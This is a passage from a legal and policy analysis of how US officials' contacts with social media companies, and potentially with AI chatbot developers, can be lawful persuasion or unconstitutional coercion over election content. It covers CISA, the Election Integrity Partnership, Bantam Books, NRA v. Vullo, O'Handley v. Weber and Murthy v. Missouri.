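Republicans in Congress began investigating these channels in 2023. The House Judiciary Committee published a report on the partnership, along with the ticket data, on November 6, 2023. At an October 2025 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, printed as *Shut Your App* (2026), Senator Eric Schmitt described a "vast censorship enterprise" that worked in secret through third parties. Participants answered that they had no power to compel a company and that platforms took no action on most of the reported posts.

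The critics have the stronger argument about CISA's authority. The Senate majority's staff asked the Department of Homeland Security for months which statute allowed CISA to handle domestic misinformation, and received no citation. The partnership itself wrote in 2021 that no federal agency had authority over false election information from domestic sources. Yet Scully testified that CISA forwarded reports without checking whether a post was foreign or American. The service was meant to help secretaries of state and state election directors, but the associations that represent them eventually recommended that CISA stop doing this work because it was so hard to tell whether a foreign adversary was involved.

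A missing legal mandate doesn't prove coercion, however. The Senate Commerce Committee majority writes that CISA "directly instructed" companies to moderate particular content. Its evidence is a summary by a lawyer for Twitter of occasions when CISA raised concerns or forwarded an official's email and Twitter took action, but forwarding an email is not an instruction. At the hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also distinguished between persuading companies to enforce their own policies and threatening them with retaliation.

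CISA's disclaimer helps its case less than it might appear to. Volokh thinks it would fall well short of dispelling any serious concern about coercion. CISA also met with the companies alongside the FBI and the Justice Department, which can investigate and prosecute.

The participants' figure of 65 percent with no action covers links from all the tickets, four-fifths of which came from researchers, so it doesn't show how companies treated reports from officials. Some evidence suggests they acted on those more often. Links about voting procedures were the most likely to disappear, and about half of the links with unfounded claims about rejected ballots were gone by December. The Center for Internet Security had filed 42 percent of the tickets on rejected ballots. CISA's own record of what it forwarded could help settle the question, but CISA did not give it to the Senate committee. Scully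 also accepted that the platforms would not have moderated the posts if nobody had reported them. The reports changed what stayed online, even if the companies made the final decision.

The charge that the partnership operated in secret is partly right. It had a public website from the first week, held open briefings that drew up to 174 people, and published its methods and totals, but it did not publish the individual tickets. Neither a user whose post disappeared nor a reporter covering the story could find out that an election office had reported the post. Outsiders had no systematic way to check the reports' accuracy until the House released the data three years later.

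A county clerk's complaint could pass through a federally funded nonprofit and a university project, the Election Integrity Partnership, before it reached Twitter, and by then it might look like a researcher's finding. Critics describe the partnership as CISA's creation. Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the House Judiciary Committee in June 2023 that he wanted to correct misperceptions about the project. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* contrasts his account with internal records. *The Long Fuse*, the partnership's own report, says that CISA interns had the idea and that the founders consulted the agency, so any account that leaves CISA out is incomplete. But it also shows that researchers chose most of the targets themselves, which doesn't fit the claim that the agency was directing a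 front organisation.

Officials and researchers sometimes reported true statements and jokes. CISA used the term "malinformation" for factual information used out of context to mislead or harm. Almost half of the partnership's tickets involved an exaggerated issue, and an exaggeration can start from a real event. In one case that the partnership presents as a success, a civil society group reported a well-meaning Facebook post about marks on ballots because the post's advice did not apply in every locality. Analysts passed it to Facebook and Twitter. A reply from the local election office would have corrected the post without putting it at risk of removal, and one local board had already replied.

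The evidence on satire is thinner. The House report's list of people and outlets whose posts the partnership had reported includes the Babylon Bee, a satirical site. Its inclusion doesn't establish that the post was a joke, that the ticket reached a platform or that the platform acted on it. In a clearer example, Colorado officials used CISA's channel to report Twitter accounts that imitated the state government, at least one of which called itself a parody. Election offices have good reason to worry about impostors in the week before a vote, but officials in a hurry can easily mistake parody for impersonation.

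Critics also accuse the partnership of political bias. The partnership found that the main repeat spreaders of false claims were verified accounts belonging to partisan outlets, influencers and politicians, including President Trump and his family. This finding could reflect who was spreading falsehoods in 2020 or whom the analysts chose to watch. The partnership acknowledged that its data reflected the biases of the people who could create tickets. It also let the Democratic National Committee file reports, which made the accusation harder to answer, and *The Long Fuse* names no Republican counterpart.

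Some of the critics' claims are inaccurate. The Senate majority writes that the partnership sent social media companies more than 600 requests to remove content, but the partnership shared at most 363 tickets with anyone outside it, some of them only for information or to suggest a fact-check. In its subtitle, the majority blames the Biden administration for turning CISA into "the Thought Police", but the 2020 switchboarding took place while Donald Trump was president. Schmitt himself told the hearing that technology companies had been censoring posts long before Biden took office. That weakens the inference that they removed a post because an official had asked.

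### The closures, and who does the work now

CISA stopped switchboarding in early 2022. Scully said it took too much staff time and did not mention the Constitution. The Center for Internet Security and the partnership continued through that year's midterms. Meanwhile, several states and social media users had sued over federal contacts with platforms. KRDO (2024) reported that since 2021, under pressure from Republican lawmakers, the platforms had moved away from many of their election safeguards.

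On March 5, 2024, when fifteen states held presidential primaries, federal officials told journalists that they no longer communicated with social media companies about disinformation and that court cases had fundamentally changed the relationship, according to CyberScoop's *CISA* (2024). CyberScoop also reports that CISA kept talking to technology companies about security and about services for election offices. A group of senators still wanted written confirmation that switchboarding had ended, and they gave CISA until October 22 to reply in a letter published by Senator Marshall's office (2024).

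Stanford's project ended the same year. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that the university was winding down the Internet Observatory after most of its staff had left. Stanford denied giving in to outside pressure and said the founding grants were running out. Legal costs and congressional demands had made the work expensive. The partnership said on its website that it would not work on the 2024 election or any later one. The University of Washington's center continued to study election rumours.

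The federal government dismantled most of the rest within months. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, when its legal mandate expired, and the department shut the smaller office that replaced it in April 2025. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order against federal censorship. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. The same month, CISA put staff who had worked on elections and misinformation on leave and paused its election security work for a review. It also stopped funding the EI-ISAC, and the Center for Internet Security then stopped supporting it.

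These cuts went well beyond the practice critics had attacked. CISA had stopped forwarding posts three years earlier. The EI-ISAC also warned election offices about hackers, work that had little to do with anyone's speech.

Some election officials might not want a federal agency to resume relaying their reports to social media companies. In testimony published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), a witness accused the White House of promoting false claims about the 2020 election and using its investigative powers to support them. Whether or not the accusation is fair, an election office that distrusted the federal government would probably not send its corrections through a federal agency.

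State and local offices now contact technology companies themselves. In 2024, officials in battleground states tried to get accurate information to Elon Musk, who owned X (formerly Twitter) and was spreading election falsehoods there. For chatbots, Democracy Works supplies voting data and the National Association of Secretaries of State arranges some of the briefings. A secretary of state can usually get a company to answer a letter, but a county clerk who finds a wrong polling place in a chatbot's answer can report it only through the feedback button available to all users.

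## When official pressure breaks the First Amendment: Bantam Books, O'Handley and Vullo

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from governments, not from private companies. Twitter could remove a post that California had no power to ban, and OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from discussing a subject even if Congress couldn't ban discussion of it. Officials may therefore be tempted to ask companies to suppress speech that the government couldn't order them to suppress. The Supreme Court first ruled on this kind of request in Bantam Books v. Sullivan, a 1963 case about paperbacks and magazines.

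### The notices to Rhode Island's booksellers

Many Americans in the 1950s blamed lurid books, comics and films for teenage crime. States could ban obscene material, but the Supreme Court defined obscenity narrowly and gave trashy books the same protection as serious ones. Prosecuting a bookseller took months and might fail. In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which found a quicker way to suppress books.

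The commission's members voted on which publications were unsuitable for minors and sent booksellers notices listing 106 of these titles. As Lakier recounts, the commission used the notices to thank booksellers for their cooperation in removing the titles, and to tell them that the local police chief had the same list and that the state's attorney general would act if anyone failed to comply. Police officers sometimes called a few days later to ask what a shop had done. Nearly all the booksellers removed the titles, often at once, and in 1960 the commission took most of the credit for the "new look" of the state's newsstands.

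The commission couldn't ban a book or prosecute anyone. Rhode Island's highest court reasoned that a bookseller could ignore the notice and risk only a prosecution, which would fail if the book wasn't obscene. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. A shop earns little from any one title, while an obscenity charge could ruin the owner's reputation even if a jury acquitted, so most owners would drop the book. The commission could therefore suppress legal books without having to defend its list before a judge.

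Brennan still allowed police to tell a distributor privately that a book seemed illegal, provided they were trying to help the distributor obey the law.

The Court never asked which of the 106 publications were obscene. Lakier takes this to mean that officials break the rule when they use threats to suppress speech, even if they could have banned some of that speech lawfully. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A state could therefore probably punish someone who deliberately spread a false voting deadline, but it would need to use a law and a court rather than threaten the company that carried the message.

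### The NRA and its insurers

The Supreme Court did not decide another case of this kind for 61 years. It began in New York, where Maria Vullo ran the state department that regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members NRA-branded insurance. In 2017, after a tip from a gun-control group, Vullo investigated a policy called Carry Guard. It covered intentional criminal acts, which New York law forbids insurers to cover, and the NRA had promoted it without a licence.

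According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in February 2018, shortly after a mass shooting at a Florida school. She allegedly told them that her department would be less interested in pursuing violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed to cut back its NRA business. In April she sent insurers and banks letters about the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies later admitted breaking insurance law, paid millions of dollars in fines and promised not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance, even where it was lawful.

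In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA. The NRA only had to allege conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" and that aimed to punish or suppress speech. The insurers had broken the law, but a regulator may not use a genuine violation as leverage against somebody's opinions. The claim also held even though insurance isn't speech, because Vullo's alleged target was the NRA's advocacy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion, as The Volokh Conspiracy quotes it, treats a coercive offer of leniency ("comply and I'll look the other way") as equivalent to a threat to prosecute.

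The Court had to assume at that stage that the NRA's account was true. Vullo's lawyer called the allegations about the Lloyd's meetings false, according to the ABA Journal. No jury decided whose account was true. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, dismissed the suit in 2025 after the Supreme Court sent it back, according to the wiki article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

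The Second Circuit relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier rulings had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Most earlier cases had involved pressure on businesses that carry speech, such as bookshops, and the judges thought that a regulator in 2018 might not have known the rule also covered insurers. The NRA therefore collected no damages, although it had won on the legal principle. The 2024 decision would make it harder for an official who threatened an AI company today to claim ignorance of the rule. Qualified immunity also doesn't stop a court from ordering an official to end the threats.

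### What courts look for

Appeals courts have developed four factors for telling persuasion from coercion. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn't Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* gives the Second Circuit's version: the official's wording and tone, regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and, "perhaps most importantly", whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Volokh (2024), in *The Future of Government Pressure on Social Media Platforms*, collects cases illustrating each factor. He was one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, though his essay gives examples on both sides.

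An official's wording can show that they are only making an argument. In 1980 a New York City official asked department stores not to sell a board game that mocked people on welfare, and wrote that their cooperation "would be a genuine public service". The Second Circuit saw this as a sincere plea. Rhode Island's notices, by contrast, read almost like orders. But tone is the easiest factor to disguise. Vullo's letters used mild language, which is partly why the Second Circuit originally ruled in her favor.

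An official's authority affects how easily the recipient of a request can refuse it. The official who disliked the board game ran the city's welfare agency and had no enforcement power over shops. Volokh wonders how the case would have looked if that official had been the sheriff. Vullo could open investigations, bring civil charges and refer companies for prosecution. Still, an official doesn't need direct power over a company to coerce it. The borough president of Staten Island had no direct control over billboards when he complained to a billboard company about an anti-gay message. The Second Circuit let the resulting lawsuit proceed because his letter pointedly mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company drew from its billboards there.

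The recipient's reaction helps to show what a vague message meant. In Pleasantville, New York, a village trustee wrote to the chamber of commerce about an advertisement in its newspaper that criticised local officials. The chamber stopped publishing the paper, and directors of the chamber testified that they feared a boycott or selective enforcement of village rules. But companies don't always admit to being afraid, since those that want to stay on good terms with an official have a reason to say the decision was their own. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site, after Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, demanded this. Card company executives denied that he had coerced them, but the Seventh Circuit found that he had. After Vullo, a threat can be unlawful even if the recipient ignores it.

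A mention of consequences is usually the strongest evidence of coercion, because an official who only wants to persuade has little reason to bring them up. Dart's letter alluded to money-laundering law, and a memo by his staff had suggested approaching the card companies with "reminders" of their own potential liability. The Lloyd's case shows that the consequence can also be a favour, such as dropping an unrelated investigation.

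Sotomayor called such considerations "helpful guideposts", so they are not a checklist. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to criticise the Second Circuit for judging the facts of the Vullo case one at a time. Bloomberg Law's commentary argues that the decision left the boundaries unclear, and officials who write to companies would probably agree. A stricter checklist would be easier to follow, but a regulator could evade it by writing politely and leaving the bargain for a private meeting.

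### California's report about a tweet

O'Handley, decided a year before Vullo, is the most relevant ruling for election offices. In 2018, California set up an Office of Elections Cybersecurity within its secretary of state's office to monitor and counter false or misleading information about elections. Twitter gave this office access to its Partner Support Portal, where approved organisations could report posts for faster review. Election officials in at least 38 states had access.

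On November 12, 2020, the political commentator Rogan O'Handley tweeted that election fraud was rampant, named California as "one of the culprits" and called for an audit of every ballot in the state. Five days later the office reported his post through the portal. The office wrote that he ignored the fact that the state audits votes, and that his post created "disinformation and distrust". Twitter labelled the fraud claim as disputed, limited other users' access to the tweet and gave O'Handley a strike under its rules. He received four more strikes in early 2021 for posts suggesting that the election was rigged, but he didn't allege that California had reported any of those posts. Twitter suspended his account that February and restored it in December 2022.

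The most striking evidence in his lawsuit was the office's boast that Facebook and Twitter had promptly removed 98 percent of the nearly 300 posts it reported. The office's figure combines the two companies, so Twitter's own removal rate is unknown. It is far higher than the 35 percent of links on which platforms visibly acted in the Election Integrity Partnership's data. The companies may have felt unable to refuse a state government, or the office may have reported only posts that clearly broke the rules. Comparing how often the companies removed similar posts reported by ordinary users would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

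In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of O'Handley's federal claims. The court's reasoning touches on all four factors, though the opinion doesn't go through them by name. The office gave a reason in its message and, at most, asked Twitter to remove the post. It had no enforcement power over Twitter. Twitter had built the portal voluntarily because it valued outside reports, and nothing in the complaint suggested that it felt threatened. The office mentioned no penalty for refusing and offered no reward for agreeing, and the court called the message a request "with no strings attached".

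O'Handley also argued that Twitter had in effect become part of the government. If so, Twitter's decisions would have been "state action", and the company would have had to respect his constitutional rights. The Ninth Circuit has accepted this argument in other cases, including one in which Las Vegas police had trained a casino's security guards and authorised them to issue citations. But Twitter had punished O'Handley under its own rules, which he had accepted when he opened his account, and its employees made their own decisions about the posts that officials reported. The judges thought the 98 percent figure showed only that the state and the companies had similar aims. The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, adds that holding Twitter liable would probably have violated the company's First Amendment rights.

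The Ninth Circuit later applied the ruling to a lawsuit by the activist group Judicial Watch. YouTube had removed the group's video about election integrity after hearing from the same California office. The ruling binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. An election office there that politely reports a wrong chatbot answer, without a threat or an offer of reward, is fairly safe legally.

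O'Handley argued that a request from an agency with regulatory power is intimidating in itself. That rule would go too far, because it would prevent regulators from making even harmless requests, and under Vullo that power is relevant but not decisive. Lakier puts the Ninth Circuit's ruling among those that wrongly require pressure strong enough to "overwhelm" a company. But the court used that word about positive incentives, and for threats it asked only whether officials had threatened adverse consequences. Her criticism still has some force, since the Supreme Court later made clear in Vullo that a modest favour can be coercive too. It probably wouldn't change the result, because California offered Twitter nothing.

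The court is less convincing on secrecy. It held that California could share its views directly with Twitter instead of speaking in public. That may be right legally, but the office could have replied to O'Handley's tweet by explaining how California audits its votes, and he could have argued back. His tweet was also mostly a contested claim and a political demand. The state could point out that it audited its votes, but whether the audits were good enough was debatable.

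### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

O'Handley wrote his own tweet, so it was clearly speech. A chatbot's answer has no human author in the usual sense. If the answer isn't speech, the developer may have less protection against officials who want to change it.

The best argument for the developer comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate content. The Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a curated feed as protected editorial decisions. Volokh notes that the Court left open whether states could stop platforms from removing individual posts or users. AI developers make comparable choices when they train a model to treat political views even-handedly or tell it which sources to trust. Someone also made such a choice when they instructed Grok to ignore certain critics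 of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

But a developer doesn't choose each sentence its model produces, and often can't predict it. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. The doubt is greatest for simple mistakes, such as a false registration deadline, which express nobody's opinion. The editorial argument is much stronger for a policy of refusing to recommend candidates, because people at the company deliberately adopted it.

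Another argument relies on the user's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing before the post office would deliver foreign mail it considered communist propaganda. The decision rested on the recipients' rights. By the same reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot about voting by mail has an interest in getting the answer without government interference, whoever or whatever produced it. A sceptic could reply that people wrote the propaganda, and that the right to receive speech doesn't cover a chatbot's answer if the answer isn't speech.

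A federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so the court never gave a final answer.

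That ruling gives officials little support for pressuring developers, because it came early in a private lawsuit over a death and the judge left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Vullo also suggests that the First Amendment may apply even if it isn't. The insurers' policies in that case weren't speech, but pressure on the insurers was unlawful if its purpose was to silence the NRA. Similarly, an official who pressed a developer to stop its chatbot from citing a particular newspaper would be targeting the newspaper's speech, even if a court decided that the chatbot's output wasn't speech.

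### Where scholars would draw the line

Before 2024, similar letters could lead to opposite results. The borough president who wrote about a billboard on Staten Island had to face a lawsuit. In New Hope, Pennsylvania, local officials wrote to a bank asking it to remove billboards from land it owned and hoped to develop. The bank agreed, and its manager testified that it wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". The Third Circuit still dismissed the billboard company's claim in 1984, partly because the worst the council could threaten was a civil or administrative case under a zoning law it hadn't yet drafted.

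Lakier thinks the Third Circuit should have asked whether the officials were trying to get around the limits on their power, instead of measuring how much force they had used. She reads Vullo as banning officials from using threats or favours to suppress speech, however small the threat and whether or not it works.

Her case for a strict rule rests on the incentives of companies that carry other people's speech. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses US broadcasters, warned radio stations about songs that promoted drugs, and its staff circulated a list of 22 titles. Stations across the country stopped playing them. A station lost almost nothing by dropping 22 songs, while losing its licence could have destroyed it. Steel companies had much more to lose by giving in to President Kennedy over prices, and they raised them again within a year. An AI developer is more like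 the radio station, because it loses very little by changing how a chatbot answers one political question. Even a weak threat might be enough to make it comply.

However, Lakier argues that official pressure can also serve democracy, because a few companies control much of the public debate and voters have no direct say in how they use that power. Elected officials can voice widely shared complaints about these companies. Daphne Keller, an expert on platform regulation whom Lakier cites, thinks it would be undemocratic to stop politicians, once elected, from arguing for the policies they campaigned on. Election officials also have expertise that companies lack, and their warnings can improve the companies' decisions.

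This argument is strongest when officials speak in public. Sheriff Dart's staff told the card companies that he would soon hold a press conference and that its tone would depend on whether they dropped Backpage. They dropped it, so he never had to defend in public his far-fetched suggestion that processing the site's payments could make them criminals. Lakier would bar officials from offering silence in exchange for compliance, though they could still condemn a company as harshly as they liked. She is asking courts to go further than they have, since they have been reluctant to treat the threat of bad publicity as coercion.

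The main objection is that a strict rule could make officials afraid to speak at all. Vullo argued that a ruling against her would "wreak havoc at all levels of government". Lakier replies that officials can protect themselves by explaining their reasons and the limits of their powers. Rhode Island's commission did neither, and its notices gave no reason for listing a book. An election office can easily take this precaution by sending the developer a copy of the wrong answer, the correct date and the statute that sets it, and adding that the developer is free to disagree.

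Volokh is less certain where the line belongs. He accepts that officials may generally try to persuade, but wonders whether many harmless requests could add up to a harmful system. He compares them with searches. Airport screeners who find drugs while looking for weapons may tell the police, but the Ninth Circuit has objected when such reports came from an established relationship that official policy encouraged, especially one with cash rewards. Regular requests to remove posts might pose a similar danger even if none contained a threat. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit took a similar view of federal contacts with social media companies, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Volokh calls his analogies imperfect and suggests that Congress may be better placed than judges to draw the line.

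Lakier thinks the Fifth Circuit's approach would prohibit too much. She cites the law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat, who pointed out that under that approach, the FBI would violate the First Amendment if it persuaded a platform to close an account run by the terrorist group ISIS. Her rule is better for administrative facts, since election offices need to send corrections whenever a date changes. But Volokh's worry is reasonable for contested claims, where regular private contact carries a greater risk of capture.

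Both scholars write mainly about officials who want speech taken down. Officials who ask a company to correct its chatbot are also asking it to say something new. Lakier reports that no court has decided whether officials violate the First Amendment when they pressure a company to spread a message, although officials have often done so, as when the Nixon White House demanded friendlier television coverage. The Supreme Court has long held that a state can't force a newspaper to print a politician's reply. If officials may not do indirectly what they can't do directly, then threatening a developer until its chatbot repeats the government's view should be unlawful too.

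## Murthy v. Missouri and the 2026 consent decree

Under *Vullo*, a company can sue officials who have threatened it, but its users have a much harder time suing. Two states and five social media users found this when they sued over federal pressure on Facebook, Twitter and other platforms. Their case lasted almost four years and ended in a settlement in March 2026, without a final ruling on whether any official had broken the law.

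### From the complaint to the Supreme Court

Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies on May 5, 2022. Five people joined them that August: three doctors who had questioned lockdowns and vaccine mandates; Jim Hoft, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit; and Jill Hines, who campaigned against mandates in Louisiana. The five said that platforms had removed or demoted their posts about COVID-19 or elections because the government wanted them to.

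On July 4, 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal trial judge in Louisiana, issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It covered, among others, the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and CISA, which had forwarded election officials' reports to platforms. The order barred them from "urging" or "encouraging" platforms to remove protected speech, so even a polite request could have violated it.

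The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Louisiana, narrowed the injunction that autumn. It removed the State Department and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from the order, and it limited the ban to coercion and "significant" encouragement. The judges thought the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably coerced platforms. They thought the CDC and CISA had encouraged removals strongly enough to break the law, though without coercing anyone.

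The Supreme Court suspended the injunction and then, on June 26, 2024, reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in *Murthy v. Missouri* that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek an injunction. The Court therefore did not rule on the Fifth Circuit's test for encouragement, and it remains unsettled whether frequent, friendly government contact with a company can violate the First Amendment.

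### Why the plaintiffs lacked standing

The plaintiffs sued officials over posts that platforms had restricted, so a court order would help only if the officials were causing the restrictions. The plaintiffs also sought to prevent future restrictions rather than to be compensated for past ones. They therefore had to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff's speech in response to the actions of at least one of the officials.

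The platforms had their own motives for moderating posts. Facebook had removed some false health claims since 2018 and expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Platforms also sometimes told officials that a post didn't break their rules. A removal that followed an official's email might therefore have happened anyway. To rule that out, Barrett wanted evidence that a specific official had pressed a specific platform about a topic before that platform restricted a specific plaintiff's speech on it.

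Most of the claims failed this test. The states said Facebook had demoted a Louisiana legislator's post about children and the vaccine, but they never said when, so nobody could tell whether Facebook acted before or after the CDC contacted it. Hoft pointed to a CISA spreadsheet that listed an article from his site. The Election Integrity Partnership, not CISA, had reported the article, and the spreadsheet didn't show whether Twitter had done anything about it.

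Hines came closest to linking Facebook's restrictions to the government. In May 2022, Facebook restricted her account over an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers, a little over a year after the CDC had warned the company about unsubstantiated claims of side effects. But Facebook had begun limiting the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacted the company and before most of its contact with the CDC.

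Even proof that the government had caused a past restriction would not have given the plaintiffs standing to seek an injunction. By the time Hines joined the suit, federal contacts with platforms about COVID-19 had become rare. CISA had stopped forwarding reports to platforms, and the government told the Court that the agency would not resume for the 2024 election. An injunction might also have changed nothing, because platforms could keep any rule they had adopted under pressure. Facebook restricted more of Hines's posts in spring 2023, while the government was winding down its pandemic response.

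### The dissent's answer

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority demanded too much proof. He focused on Hines's claim involving Facebook and the White House, because one plaintiff with standing would have required the Court to decide whether the pressure was lawful. In 2021 a White House adviser told Facebook that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it". The press secretary called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, mentioned President Biden's support for antitrust enforcement. That July, Biden said the platforms were "killing people". Facebook asked officials how to "get back to a good place" with the White House, and it tightened its rules several times that year. Hines posted the kind of material those rules targeted, so Alito considered the restrictions on her a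 predictable effect of the pressure.

Alito relied on a 2019 case in which New York had standing to challenge a census question about citizenship because it would probably discourage some noncitizen households from responding. The Court hadn't required the state to identify those households. Barrett replied that the evidence in the census case tied lower response rates to the question itself, whereas Facebook had been restricting Hines before the White House got involved. Alito also rejected the idea that the danger had passed by August 2022. He wrote that the threats "did not come with expiration dates" and that the tightened rules were still in force.

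Alito has the better argument about the past restrictions. When officials get a company to tighten a general rule, the change affects a huge number of posts, and no user can prove which removals depended on it. Barrett's test therefore makes it easier to sue over a request about one post than over a campaign to change the rules. The majority is more convincing on the remedy, because ordering officials to stop would not have made Facebook withdraw a rule it was free to keep.

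Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that challenging "backdoor censorship" had become much harder. The advocacy group Free Press responded more warmly, arguing that officials should sometimes give platforms factual information, including about threats to elections. The two reactions are compatible. The Court decided the case on standing and did not separate useful information from threats, so the ruling makes both hard to challenge.

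### What the decree forbids

The case then went back to Doughty, who in November 2024 allowed the plaintiffs to collect more evidence of their standing. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order against federal censorship, in which he accused the previous administration of silencing Americans through social media companies. The court paused the collection of evidence two weeks later, and the two sides agreed to file arguments about what the order meant for the case. Before filing them, they signed a settlement on March 23, 2026. McFarland (2026) reports in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* that Doughty approved it on March 25.

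The settlement is a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA. They may not threaten a platform with legal, regulatory or economic punishment unless it removes or reduces protected speech. They also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a platform's moderation decisions. Oddly, the decree leaves out the White House and the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit thought had coerced platforms, and includes the CDC and CISA, which it thought had not. The decree also omits the Fifth Circuit's ban on significant encouragement.

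The decree applies to five platforms: Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It covers no AI developer, and although Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Facebook, it names only the platforms, so it doesn't reach Gemini or Meta's chatbot. It also deals only with the removal or reduction of posts, so it would not stop an official from pressing a company to say something new.

The decree protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. The remaining individual plaintiffs are Hines, Hoft and one of the doctors, Aaron Kheriaty. For Missouri and Louisiana, the decree covers state agencies and officials acting in their official capacity. It therefore protects a post by Missouri's election office but not the same post by a Missouri voter.

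The decree lasts ten years, and only the parties can enforce it. They must first tell the agency what it did wrong and give it at least 15 business days to investigate and fix the problem. If it doesn't, the judge can order the removal or retraction of the offending statement and declare it void. The decree doesn't provide for fines or damages, and it doesn't let the judge make a platform restore a post. If CISA threatened X in late October over a post, the agency's time to respond would end after Election Day.

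Because the decree forbids the threat itself, the plaintiffs could probably enforce it without proving that a platform had acted on the threat. Proving that was the hardest part of their case in the Supreme Court. The government also agreed not to dispute that the plaintiffs were the winning side when they claim their legal fees.

Paragraph 24 matters most to officials who want to correct mistakes. It lets them give platforms information that the companies are "free to use as they wish". They may also call posts inaccurate, wrong or contrary to the administration's views, as long as they don't also threaten punishment. CISA had taken a similar approach in its emails, typically promising to take no action, favourable or unfavourable, based on what a company did with a report. This standard plainly allows an official to email a platform the right registration deadline. Less reassuringly, it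 also allows an official to complain about somebody's opinion.

The paragraph doesn't bind state election offices or settle the law for anyone else. Still, the states had asked in 2022 for an order to stop officials from urging platforms to remove speech, and by 2026 they had accepted that officials may tell a company that a post is wrong.

### Who could sue over a chatbot's answer

The reasoning in *Murthy* would make a lawsuit over a chatbot even harder for a user to win. Hines knew which of her posts Facebook had restricted and roughly when. If a federal official privately threatened a developer until its chatbot stopped mentioning a court ruling about mail ballots, a voter who asked about mail ballots would get an incomplete answer, with no deleted post, notice or date to use as evidence. The omission could also result from ordinary variation between answers, a model update, a changed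 web page or a new instruction from the developer, and developers have their own reasons for caution about elections.

The voter would also have to show a personal injury. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* claimed a "right to listen" to people whose posts the platforms had restricted. The Supreme Court called this theory "startlingly broad" and required a specific connection between the listener and the speaker. Its examples were professors who could challenge the refusal of a visa to a foreigner they had invited to speak at a conference, and prescription drug buyers who could challenge a ban on advertising the prices.

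A voter asking about their own ballot looks a little like those customers, since both need specific information for a practical purpose. But the pharmacies were identifiable speakers, and it isn't clear who the speaker is when a chatbot answers. The voter would still have to prove that an official caused the omission and was likely to cause another. Even then, an order against the official wouldn't require the developer to restore the omitted information.

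A newspaper might have a stronger case if a chatbot stopped citing it after an official complained. The newspaper could point to its own speech and perhaps to tests from before and after the change, but it would still need evidence of what the official had said to the developer. The plaintiffs in the Missouri case got more than 20,000 pages of documents, but only because a judge ordered the government to hand over evidence. Someone with nothing but a suspicious answer might not get such an order.

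State officials are easier to sue for damages than federal ones, because a federal statute allows people to sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. McFarland reports that Representative Harriet Hageman has proposed a similar law for federal employees, but the House has not voted on it. Barrett noted that in a suit for compensation, tracing the past injury would be "the whole ball game", so the plaintiff wouldn't have to show that further pressure was likely. A person who could trace a loss to a secretary of state's threat could therefore seek damages, although qualified immunity might still protect the official.

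The developer itself could sue much more easily. It would have the official's email or notes of the call, and it would know why it had changed the answer. The court wouldn't have to guess how an independent company had reacted, because that company would be the plaintiff.

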